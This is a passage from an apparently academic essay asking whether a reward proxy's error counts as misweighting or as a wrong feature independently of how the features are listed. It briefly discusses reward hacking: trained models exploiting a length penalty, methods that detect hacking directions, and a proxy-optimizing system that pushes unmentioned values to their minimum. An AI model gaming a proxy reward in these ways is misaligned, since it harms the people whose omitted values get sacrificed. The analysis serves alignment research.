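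By this test, "the proxy omits ramp speed" is meaningful if only the features' units and order can change, but not if v + u can replace u as a feature. The test doesn't determine which changes to allow. For masses, weighing does. For traffic, separate speed sensors on the highway and the ramp would give v and u up to a choice of units, but an engineer could still add the two readings or install a system that reports only the total.

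Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, objects that the test rules out too much. Any unambiguous claim that fails the test can pass if it is reworded to state its hidden dependence on measurement. The claim about the sun passes once it includes the unit. Likewise, "P is misweighted relative to the features v + 2u and v − 0.5u" is true however we write the rewards.

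That preserves the label but makes it easy to apply. For any two linearly independent rewards, the error is a misweighting relative to one list of features, an omission relative to another and a substitution relative to a third. An engineer learns something about the proxy from such a label only if there is a reason to care about the list it refers to.

### Are the features contrived?

A natural objection is that nobody would measure v − 0.5u. On this view, speeds are real quantities, and the example contains a misweighting only because someone mixed them in odd proportions.

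The complaint has some force, but it doesn't apply to the whole table. Total speed is as ordinary as highway speed, and −u is only ramp speed with its sign reversed. These features are enough to make the same error an omission, a substitution and an addition. A misweighting doesn't need odd proportions either. If the features are the speed gap between the two groups, v − u, and the ramp speed, u, then R = (v − u) + 2u and P = (v − u) + u. The true weights are (1, 2) and the proxy weights are (1, 1), so the proxy's only error is to give ramp speed half the weight it should have. Drivers know the speed gap from merging, although it would be strange to reward a large one.

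Algebraically, the speeds are no more basic than their mixtures. Someone who started with a and b as the basic features would write the ramp speed as 0.4a − 0.4b, which would look as contrived to them as v − 0.5u does to a driver. Each feature in one list is a mixture of the features in the other, and the rule for converting weights works the same way in both directions.

One might still hope to draw a line that admits modest changes and excludes contrived ones. The trouble is that modest changes add up. The list (v + 2u, v − 0.5u) is only five short steps from (v, u):

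1. Double the scale of the ramp speed, which gives (v, 2u).
2. Add the second feature to the first, which gives (v + 2u, 2u).
3. Change the scale of the second feature again, which gives (v + 2u, 2.5u).
4. Subtract the first feature from the second, which gives (v + 2u, 0.5u − v).
5. Reverse the sign of the second feature, which gives (v + 2u, v − 0.5u).

Each step is a change of scale, a sum, a difference or a change of sign. If two changes each alter nothing of substance, making one after the other shouldn't either. Chains of these steps can produce every invertible change of features, as in the usual method for solving simultaneous equations. Anyone who accepts total speed as a harmless replacement for ramp speed, along with changes of scale and sign, has therefore accepted all the other lists too.

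To keep the labels distinct, a designer has to reject the sum in step 2 and claim that ramp speed is a proper feature and that v + 2u is not. Something outside the algebra would have to justify that claim, perhaps what people value or what the cars can do.

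## When no reweighting can reach the true reward

One version of the distinction is unchanged by any invertible change of features, because it depends on the span of the designer's features rather than on particular weights. In this version, an error is a misweighting if the true reward lies in the span, meaning that some choice of weights would produce it. Otherwise, it is a wrong-feature error.

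In the highway merge, the true reward is v + u (highway speed plus ramp speed) and the proxy is v. If the designer's features are v and u, the proxy is misweighted, because weights of 1 and 1 would give the true reward. If the only feature is v, no weight gives the true reward. A weight of 1 gives waiting its correct score of 60 but gives merging 50 instead of 90, and any weight that corrects the score for merging makes the score for waiting wrong.

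*Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) states the test formally for a system that repeatedly chooses one of N actions. Let each row of a matrix X hold the features of one action, and let R be the list of true rewards. The true reward is out of reach if

min ‖Xw − R‖ > 0

where the minimum is over all weights w. Even the best weights then leave some distance between the rewards they produce and the true ones.

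Switching to another basis of the same span can't change the result. The merge error had a different label under each of the four lists. Those lists all have the same span, which contains v + u, so the error now counts as a misweighting under all of them.

### Harmless differences

Taken literally, this test is too strict, because a reward outside the span can rank all policies exactly as a reward inside it does. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list every difference of this kind. Two rewards rank policies alike exactly when they differ by some combination of three changes:

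- multiplying the reward by a positive number;
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action without changing its average;
- *potential shaping*, which picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′.

Shaping is harmless because its terms cancel over a run:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The starting state s₀ doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount. Suppose a delivery robot's only feature is whether it has just delivered a parcel. Adding a shaping term based on its distance from the door takes the reward out of the span but doesn't change the ranking of policies. A fairer test is therefore whether the span contains any reward that ranks policies as the true reward does.

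Rewards can pass this fairer test even when their numbers are far off. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) describes a choice between two actions with true rewards of 20 and 3, which a model with one feature cannot fit exactly. If, for instance, the feature is 3 for the better action and 1 for the other, the closest fit has a weight of 5.75. It predicts 17.25 and 5.75, missing both rewards by 2.75, but picks the right action. With true rewards of 20 and 18, the closest fit misses both by 8.5, more than four times the gap between them, but still picks the right action because any positive weight does.

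Small numerical errors can also be serious. As Skalse and Abate point out, two rewards can be arbitrarily close and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, 0.001R and −0.001R are almost equal. The distance between the true reward and the span is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the error will do.

### How the list decides the label

The span test still depends on the list of features. Suppose the designer uses one feature for each combination of state and action, equal to 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. A grid of 25 cells with four possible moves needs 100 of these features. The weight on each is the reward for that state and action, so the span contains every possible reward on the grid, and every error is a misweighting. Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*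 that such features remove the risk of choosing the wrong ones in discrete environments.

The drawback is that the designer would have to judge every state separately, and a system that tracks ten on-off conditions has 1,024 of them. Even a separate weight for each state can't express the true reward if the states leave out something that reward depends on. For example, if the state records an animal's position but not its thirst, no weights can reward a visit to the water only when the animal is thirsty.

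At the other extreme, the proxy is the only feature. The span then contains only multiples of the proxy, so every error is a wrong-feature error unless the true reward is one of those multiples.

Between these extremes, adding features to the list can turn a wrong-feature error into a misweighting but never the reverse, because adding features cannot shrink the span. One extra feature, the difference R − P between the true reward and the proxy, is always enough, because adding it to the proxy gives the true reward. But anyone who could measure that difference would already have the true reward.

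How the published examples are classified also depends on the feature list. Pan and colleagues replaced commute time with speed in a simulator that could compute both. If both are on the list, the error is a misweighting. In a city whose sensors report only speed, the same proxy and true reward would give a wrong-feature error.

### Products of features

A true reward can lie outside the span even when the designer has measured everything relevant. Suppose driving fast is dangerous only on ice. Let f be 1 if the car drives fast and 0 otherwise, and let g be 1 if the road is icy and 0 otherwise. The true penalty is the product fg, which is 1 for driving fast on ice and 0 otherwise.

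No weighted sum of f and g can reproduce this, even with a constant added. If the weight on f is a, driving fast adds a penalty of a in any weather, while the true penalty is 0 on a dry road and 1 on ice. If driving fast also saves time worth 0.3, the best policy is to drive fast on dry roads and slowly on ice. But the system always drives fast if a is below 0.3 and always drives slowly if a is above 0.3.

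Speed and ice are exactly what matters here, so it would be odd to say that the designer measured the wrong things. The error is in the form of the reward, and adding fg as a third feature turns it into a misweighting without any new sensor. The span version therefore applies the wrong-feature label to two different problems: missing information, and information that the formula combines in the wrong way.

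Kusaka and colleagues tested a case of this kind in a simulated building with eight zones. A planner sets the insulation and airflow, while a controller with its own reward runs the heating and cooling. The planner has to infer the controller's reward from behaviour. The true reward contained products of the temperature deviations in two zones, but the planner's model allowed only the square of each zone's deviation.

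The planner's average return stayed between −128.4 and −129.5, about the same as the −129.6 it earned with the right features. When it ignored the controller's reactions, it earned about −153. Misweighting was just as harmless, since the planner still earned −129.9 with three weights fixed at 1 instead of their true values of 8, 3 and 8. However, the controller always followed its true reward, and the planner used the inferred reward only to predict the controller's reactions. These results therefore don't show what would happen if a system optimized the inferred reward directly.

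### Is a relation an artifact?

The span version describes a relation among the proxy, the true reward and the list of features. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (2018) uses a measure called *teaching risk* for a learner that watches a teacher but describes the world with different features. Teaching risk measures how bad a policy can be for the teacher when it looks optimal to the learner. It is also relational, because it depends on the learner's features and the teacher's reward together.

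Whether the true reward lies in the span of the features depends on which features are listed, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Once the list is settled, describing the features differently can't bring the true reward into the span. In the same way, whether someone can pay a bill with exact change depends on the price and the coins in their pocket, not on how they describe the coins.

The weak point is the phrase "the designer's features", which could mean the terms in the proxy's formula, the quantities the designer considered, the readings of the available sensors, or everything a program could compute from those readings. A city may have traffic cameras on its local streets but no term for those streets in its reward. This omission is a wrong-feature error relative to the formula but a misweighting relative to the camera readings.

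An engineer may be able to repair the formula with one line of code if the true reward lies outside the span of its terms but within the span of everything the sensors can supply. If the true reward lies outside that larger span too, adjusting weights is bound to fail.

The list of features can also change when the reward is learned. As Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, the last layer of a neural network is linear in its weights and works on features that the network has learned. If the earlier layers keep training, those features and their span change.

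### A missing feature that looks like a wrong weight

When no choice of weights gives the true reward, fitting the weights to data can produce misleading values. Suppose a city wants to save drivers time on highways (f₁) and on local streets (f₂), both in minutes saved compared with an average day. The true reward is R = f₁ + f₂, but the city measures only f₁. It asks residents to rate past days, and they report R accurately. The city then chooses the weight w that minimizes the average of (R − wf₁)².

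Both features average zero, so setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = Cov(f₁, R) / Var(f₁) = 1 + Cov(f₁, f₂) / Var(f₁)

Var(f₁) is the variance of f₁, and Cov(f₁, f₂) is its covariance with f₂, which measures how the two vary together. The last ratio is the average number of minutes drivers save on local streets for each minute they save on highways. On ordinary days, both savings depend on how many people are driving. If the ratio is 0.8, the fitted weight is 1.8.

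Statisticians call the extra 0.8 *omitted-variable bias*. Changing the proxy's weight from 1.8 to 1 makes it worse on ordinary days, even though the true reward has a weight of 1 and the difference looks like a misweighting. The larger weight works better because highway time also carries information about the local streets. If both features have a variance of 1, changing the weight to 1 raises the average squared error from 0.36 to 1.

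Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't assume linear relationships. If an outcome is the sum of an effect of X and an effect of Z, a model that uses only X learns X's effect plus the part of Z's effect that can be predicted from X. In one of their examples, a network predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is correlated with misuse for social reasons, and the network can infer sex from a scan, so it predicts a higher risk for any male-looking brain.

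The fitted weight works only as long as the correlation holds. Suppose the system learns to divert traffic, which saves 10 minutes on highways but adds 15 on local streets. The proxy rises by 18 while the true reward falls by 5. On data from such diversions, each minute saved on highways comes with 1.5 minutes lost on local streets, so the best weight would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

If the two features merely became independent, the right weight would be 1. With no other terms in the reward, a weight of 1.8 would be harmless, because it would only scale the reward. But if the reward also subtracted the cost of roadworks, the city would overspend to save time on highways.

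Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, states a theorem about such failures. A predictor that uses a spurious feature, one whose link to the outcome varies between environments, does worse in some environment than a predictor that uses only causal features. The theorem classifies features as causal or spurious, but highway time is partly both. Its weight is 1.8, of which 1 reflects its own value to drivers and 0.8 comes from the local streets.

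In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) use a similar fit to define how much a reward model relies on each feature. They stress that this reliance depends on the list of features and the distribution of answers as well as on the proxy. A correction that works on one set of answers can therefore fail once training changes the answers.

They trained a small language model on a learned reward and subtracted a penalty for length. At the highest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). The model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy near their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. A penalty on length also discourages hedging, because hedging takes words.

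### Splitting a reward into quality and the rest

A common way to describe a faulty reward is to split it into a true part and a spurious part. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the learned reward for a chatbot's answers as

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that an answer is acceptable, s is a spurious feature, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that measures alignment. This looks like a measure of how much of the reward is right. But for any r and q, every α below 1 gives some s that makes the equation true:

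s = (r − αq) / (1 − α)

Gans gives an example with three possible answers and α = 0.6. The table adds two other splits of the same reward.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Acceptability q | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reward r | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| s if α = 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| s if α = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| s if α = 0 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

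Answer 3 has the highest reward, so strong optimization makes the chatbot give it almost every time, and the average acceptability falls from 0.743 towards 0.4. This follows from r and q alone, so it happens whether the reward is 60% aligned or not aligned at all. Requiring s to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't determine α, because any value from 0 to 0.6 meets that condition.

Each s is a linear combination of r and q, so the splits are different bases for the same space. If q is on the designer's list, the error is a misweighting under every split. The designer could then fix it by setting the weight on s to zero, but a designer who could measure q would not need r.

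A natural way to make the split unique is to require that s be uncorrelated with q, which gives α = Cov(r, q) / Var(q), the same formula as for the fitted weight on highway time. With the frequencies in the table, α is about 0.40. If the three answers were equally common, α would be exactly 0, and the whole reward would count as spurious. If only answers 1 and 3 occurred, α would be −0.04, which is outside the permitted range. Each answer's reward and quality are the same in all three cases, so the supposed degree of alignment depends on how often people see each answer.

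Other researchers use other conditions to separate the good part of a reward from the bad:

- *HARVE* (2026) takes directions in a reward model's internal activity that correspond to reward hacking. It splits each into a part along a "style direction", which it finds by comparing long answers with short ones, and a remainder at right angles to it.
- *IR³* (2026) breaks a reward into learned features and flags those that contribute unusually much to the reward on known examples of hacking. The result depends on the features, the examples and the threshold for flagging.
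- *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) requires the reward to stay the same when only non-causal factors change, such as the length of a solution whose quality does not change.

These conditions need not agree. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a split by correlation generally differs from a split by cause. Longer answers can be better because they are more complete, but length can also go along with flattery or hedging. Removing everything that correlates with length would therefore remove some of the quality too. Pfeuffer and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where age-related changes in the brain may affect the risk of disease, so removing everything related to age from a prediction loses real information.

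Sometimes even unlimited data can't determine how an effect is divided between two inputs. Doctors often mark suspicious spots on the skin before photographing them, so a photograph shows both the spot and the mark. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that a model can then shift any amount of the effect between the mark and the image without changing any prediction.

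## What could make one list of features the right one

Misweighted and wrong-feature errors stay distinct only if there is a reason to prefer one list of features over lists that mix those features together. Philosophers of science met the same problem when they tried to measure how wrong a theory is. Most past scientific theories were false, yet some seem closer to the truth than others. Karl Popper tried to define this closeness by comparing theories' true and false consequences. In 1974, Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that Popper's definition never ranks one false theory closer to the truth than another. Tichý proposed counting a theory's errors instead, and Miller replied that the count depends on the vocabulary used to state the theory.

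### Miller's weather example

In the example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), today is hot, rainy and windy. A day is *Minnesotan* if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and *Arizonan* if it is both hot and windy or neither. Any forecast about heat, rain and wind has an exact translation into the terms hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan.

| Forecast | Translation | Errors in the original | Errors in the translation |
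|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy, windy (the truth) | Hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 | 0 |
| Not hot, rainy, windy | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 1 | 3 |
| Not hot, not rainy, windy | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 3 | 1 |

The description "not hot, not rainy, windy" has two errors in either vocabulary. "Not hot, rainy, windy" has one error in the original vocabulary and three in the new one, so changing the vocabulary reverses which description is better.

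Although the new terms look contrived, the old terms can be defined from them in the same way, as with the mixtures of speeds. A day is rainy exactly when it is both hot and Minnesotan or neither, and "windy" can be defined the same way from "hot" and "Arizonan".

The translation is a change of features, like replacing ramp speed with total speed in a reward, and it allows the same freedom in choosing them. If we write 1 for an error on a condition and 0 for a correct claim, the entry for Minnesotan is the sum of the entries for hot and rainy, except that 1 + 1 counts as 0 because two mistakes cancel. Raclavský observes in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* that suitable definitions can put any false theory as far from the truth as possible. Only a forecast with no errors has the same number of errors in every vocabulary.

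### From forecasts to rewards

Miller's argument has four steps, and each has a counterpart for rewards.

| Step | Forecasts | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Closeness to the truth depends on the number of wrong conditions | The type of error depends on which weights are zero and which differ |
| Translation | Both vocabularies express the same forecasts | Both lists of features have the same span |
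| Invariance | A change of vocabulary doesn't bring a forecast closer to the truth | A change of features doesn't alter the type of error |
| Symmetry | Logic favours neither vocabulary | Algebra favours neither list |

The steps can't all be right, because the counts differ. Anyone who wants to keep the measure has to reject one of the other three.

Miller also had a version for numerical predictions, so the problem remains even though a weight, unlike a forecast of rain, can be wrong by any amount. Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* introduces this version with the velocities of two objects. Suppose the true speeds are v = 60 km/h on the highway and u = 40 km/h on the ramp. Ann predicts 61 and 39, and Ben predicts 62 and 42, so Ann is closer on both. We could instead describe the same traffic by the speed gap, v − u, and by the gap plus the highway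 speed, 2v − u. The true values are then 20 and 80. Ann's predictions imply 22 and 83, while Ben's imply 20 and 82, so Ben is closer on both.

A more important difference is that AI systems act on rewards. If there is no fact about which of two false forecasts is closer to the truth, there is little basis for calling one better. But a system that optimizes a proxy brings about some outcome, and the true reward of that outcome is the same under every list of features. So Miller's argument may show that the type of a reward error depends on the choice of features, but it doesn't show this about the error's size.

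In Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, from 1969, the similarity of two things is measured by counting the classes that contain both or neither. Two swans and a duckling form eight possible classes, including the empty one, and any two of the birds agree on exactly four. By this count, the duckling is as similar to a swan as the swans are to each other. The swans are more alike only if some classes count for more than others. Likewise, a count of shared properties can't show that a proxy resembles the true reward until someone decides which properties matter.

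### Replies to Miller

Some philosophers reject the symmetry step because they think hot, rainy and windy are genuine properties and Minnesotan is a patchwork. In their view, only errors about genuine properties count. David Armstrong left the question of which properties are genuine to developed science.

If this reply is right, people may be unable to tell how close a theory is to the truth. Suppose someone learns only that it is rainy. If heat, rain and wind are the genuine properties, "not hot, rainy, windy" must be closer to the truth than "not hot, not rainy, windy", because the two forecasts differ only about rain. If the genuine properties might be the other three, the person can't be sure of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a partial remedy. If genuine properties are the ones that enter into causal relations, evidence could make some vocabularies more probable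 than others, and people could average over them.

This reply is awkward for rewards because a designer would need a list of genuine values rather than genuine physical properties. The physical ones are presumably things like mass and charge. Neither average speed nor commute time is genuine by that standard, so physics can't explain why one is the right feature for a traffic reward and the other is the wrong one.

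Tichý and Graham Oddie reject the translation step. Two kinds of weather are neighbours if they differ in exactly one basic condition. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" are neighbours, but their translations differ in all three conditions, so the translations are not neighbours. If the identity of a kind of weather depends partly on its neighbours, at least one of the translations must be wrong. The two counts would then measure different theories, so they wouldn't conflict.

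Raclavský defends a version of this reply. He compares vocabularies to systems of measurement, where we should convert lengths to the same unit before comparing them. If heat, rain and wind are the basic concepts, "not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan" converts to "not hot, rainy, windy", which has one error out of three. But he also holds that no conceptual system is privileged, so closeness to the truth is always relative to a system.

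The analogy with units is weaker than it looks, because converting metres to yards never reverses which of two objects is longer, whereas Miller's translation reverses which of two forecasts is better. The reply also has the odd result that two groups of forecasters can face the same weather and make what an outsider would call the same forecast, yet one group is close to the truth and the other is as far from it as possible.

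This reply is even harder to apply to rewards, because training uses only the final number. That number is the same whether the designer uses "ramp speed" or "total speed minus highway speed", even if the designer insists that the two mean different things.

Peter Gärdenfors's theory of concepts suggests another objection to the new terms. He proposes that natural properties are *convex* regions in a space of qualities, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. A hot, rainy day and a cool, dry day are both Minnesotan. A hot, dry day lies between them, since it differs from each in only one quality, but it isn't Minnesotan, so the property has a gap. But this objection assumes a space built from heat, rain and wind. In a space built from the new conditions, rain has the gap instead.

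Convexity doesn't help choose between lists of linear features, even if everyone agrees on the space. The outcomes with u above 30 form a convex region, but so do those with v + 2u above 100. Invertible linear changes turn straight lines into straight lines, so a region is convex after the change exactly when it was convex before.

### The concepts in which people value things

If the true reward expresses a person's preferences, that person's own concepts are a natural source for the list. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person's values form a linear reward, with a fixed weight on each feature. What they call the person's *ontology* gives the strength of each feature in any course of events. A person's list would be hard to find, but if people do have such lists, only the order and units of the features are left to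 choose, and all the types of error stay distinct.

In one of their examples, a child named Alice rates four stories that vary, by known amounts, in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4 give four equations, which are solved only if the features have weights of −2, 2, 1 and −1 respectively. The last story, for instance, has a strength of 3 for non-linear storytelling and 2 for moral lessons, so its value is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4.

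Other lists fit the same ratings equally well. Let s be scariness and m be moral lessons. If we replace these features with s − m and s + m, Alice's weights become −2, 2, 1 and 0. A proxy that gives moral lessons no weight but is otherwise correct omits a feature under the original list, while under the new list it includes a feature, s + m, that should have a weight of 0. Lang and Forré point out that a list with a single feature, "goodness", always fits, but nobody could measure it without already knowing the reward.

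Feedback may not even determine the weights on a given list. In another of their examples, someone rates samples of computer code without noticing any security vulnerabilities, although one sample contains one. The ratings are consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Adding one sample in which the evaluator notices a vulnerability solves the problem.

Their main theorem about changing features also concerns the span rather than the list. Suppose a linear translation turns a model's features into the person's and also matches the person's beliefs about what they observe. The model can then represent every reward and pattern of feedback that the person's features can. So a researcher doesn't need to find the person's actual list to infer the reward.

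Psychologists can look for people's concepts in other behaviour, such as how they divide a stream of events. In an experiment by Gerwien and von Stutterheim, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction of movement changed, and German speakers did not mark these changes. A change of direction tends to take a new verb in French but not in German. These divisions are real and measurable, but they differ between groups. They can also outlast the values that produced them. Someone who was once poor may go on sorting restaurants into cheap and expensive long after price has stopped mattering to them. It is then unclear whether price belongs on that person's list of features.

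People's concepts still matter because two descriptions can agree on every familiar outcome and disagree on new ones. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a machine built to maximize diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When the machine learns about atomic nuclei, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, counts as carbon. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of a typical person's abilities. Defining "person" by parts of the brain would implicitly decide whether chimpanzees are included. The article concludes that redrawing a category like this can settle a question of value.

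A traffic reward could be described as "highway speed plus ramp speed" or as "the sum of the speeds of all groups of cars". The two are equal as long as the highway and the ramp have the only groups. If the city opens a second ramp, only the sum over all groups includes the cars that start there. A designer may then have a reason to prefer one description, but only if they already have a view about whether the reward should include those cars.

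### Variables with separate causes

Causation might supply a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's concepts. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) notes that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what. He assumes that some choices of variables are better than others and defends several criteria for choosing them.

Total cholesterol is a well-known example of a badly chosen variable. It adds up several kinds of cholesterol that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind rises. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a constraint, which it attributes to Woodward among others, that a variable can serve as a cause only if interventions on it are well defined. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, show that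 ill-defined variables can also lead standard methods of causal inference to false conclusions.

Total speed has the same defect. It can rise by 10 km/h because the highway cars speed up or because the ramp cars do, and these changes may affect collisions differently. But the ambiguity disappears once the list contains a second feature to hold fixed. For example, with the mixtures a = v + 2u and b = v − 0.5u, raising v by 1 and u by 2 raises a by 5 and leaves b unchanged. More generally, if v and u can take any values independently, so can any two linearly independent mixtures of them. Requiring that each variable can change on its own therefore doesn't exclude the mixtures.

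The way the world changes the speeds could exclude them. Suppose a traffic light affects only the ramp and a speed limit affects only the highway. Each speed can then be changed separately, but changing a alone requires adjusting both the light and the limit in an exact proportion. Which controls are available depends on what the system can do.

Data can sometimes reveal such separate causes. Suppose the measured features are unknown mixtures of independent sources of variation. A standard result in statistics is that enough data determine the sources, except for their order, sign and scale, as long as at most one of them follows a bell curve. Changing the order, sign or scale keeps the types of error distinct. If all the sources follow bell curves, the data also leave their rotation undetermined, even after the sources are scaled to the same variance, and a rotation can again turn an omission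 into an addition. Casini and colleagues use independent components of this kind to detect ill-defined variables.

Some philosophers question how far causal criteria can settle the choice of features. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's account of explanation doesn't effectively constrain the choice of variables, so it either can't prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favours explanations that are too abstract. *The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* raises a further problem for Woodward's definition of an intervention when a model includes disjunctive variables. "Minnesotan" is one such variable, because a day counts as Minnesotan if it is both hot and rainy or if it is neither.

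Even a perfect list of causal variables may not include what people value. Commute time and average speed, for example, both depend on the traffic light and the speed limit, and each is, to a first approximation, a weighted sum of their effects. If the features are the effects of the light and the speed limit, a proxy that uses average speed in place of commute time has the right features with the wrong weights. The textbook example of a wrong-feature error would then be a misweighting.

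### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may explain the connection between these parts with different hidden variables, or *latents*. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two parts are independent, so X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
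- **Redundancy:** either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Measuring a small region is enough to estimate the temperature of the whole container. Given that temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region is almost no help in predicting the motion in a distant one.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. That condition requires Bob's latent to contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Alice's latent because she can work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

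The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. To guarantee a translation whichever latent Bob uses, Alice needs a latent that is a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem tolerates small errors. In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and records the median result, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. A second batch of 1,000 flips usually gives the same median. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

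When two latents are both natural for the same observables, each determines the other. This fixes the information in the latent but not its form, because any invertible function of a natural latent is also natural. If temperature is a natural latent, so is its cube. If the natural latent consists of two numbers, such as temperature and pressure, any invertible mixture of the two also qualifies. The conditions for being natural therefore leave more freedom than a choice of basis. A reward proportional to the cube of the temperature is outside the span of the temperature but inside the span of its cube, so these conditions don't settle the span test either.

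Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires that some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and that X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A suitable division might separate features such as temperature and pressure, if each were the natural latent for a different pair of observables. Each could then be replaced only by an invertible function of itself. But choosing the observables would raise the same difficulty as choosing the features.

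A variable can be natural in this sense even if the designer doesn't value it. Suppose sensors on two distant highways each reveal how many people are driving today, and their readings are independent given that number. The number of drivers is then a natural latent, but the designer may care only about how long the trips take.

### Features inside a trained model

A neural network represents each input internally as a long list of numbers called activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites these activations as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers hope the entries correspond to meaningful features.

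Requiring descriptions to use few features can remove the freedom to mix those features. If most days are either rainy or windy but not both, "rain" and "wind" describe most days with one feature each. "Rain plus wind" and "rain minus wind" contain the same information, but describing those days takes both. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a method identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary of features, apart from their order and sign. Such a dictionary would keep misweighted and wrong-feature errors distinct.

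In practice, the dictionaries depend on choices made in training. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether sparse autoencoders find a unique and complete list of features that have no simpler parts. The lists were incomplete, and when the researchers trained further sparse autoencoders on the dictionaries themselves, entries from a large dictionary often split into combinations of entries from a smaller one. They suggest either looking for better methods or choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task. Under the second option, the task helps determine what counts as a feature.

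Dictionaries also vary with the random seed used in training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half the features stay the same from one run to another, and whether a true set of features exists is still an open question. Common features with a clear meaning tend to be more stable than rare ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of wording, but together they tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions of the activation space in every run. In a synthetic test with known features, the method could recover such a region but not the individual features within it.

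For the unstable features, then, training reproduces something like a span without a preferred basis. If a proxy ignored one of these regions, a designer might be able to show that reweighting the other features could not make up for it, but the name of the missing feature would depend on the training run.

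## How the limits on action can settle the matter

The algebra of rewards gives no reason to prefer one list of features, but the *feasible set*, the set of outcomes a system can bring about, may give one. In some environments, a system can let one thing people value get worse without limit. A proxy that gives that thing too little weight then does limited harm, while a proxy that gives it no weight does unlimited harm. This contrast holds however the features are described, and in a simple model it is enough to pick out one list.

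### A model of incomplete rewards

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a designer who can't tell a system everything that matters. They describe a state of the world by L numbers, the *attributes*, which are the features that people value. The model makes four assumptions:

- The true reward U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
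- Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.
- The proxy is continuous and rises with every attribute it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them.

The system starts in a feasible state and gradually changes it until the proxy reward approaches its highest possible value. The model doesn't specify the route or the speed, so its results describe where the system ends up.

If the system settles in a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were still above its bound, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy reward, so the state could not have been final.

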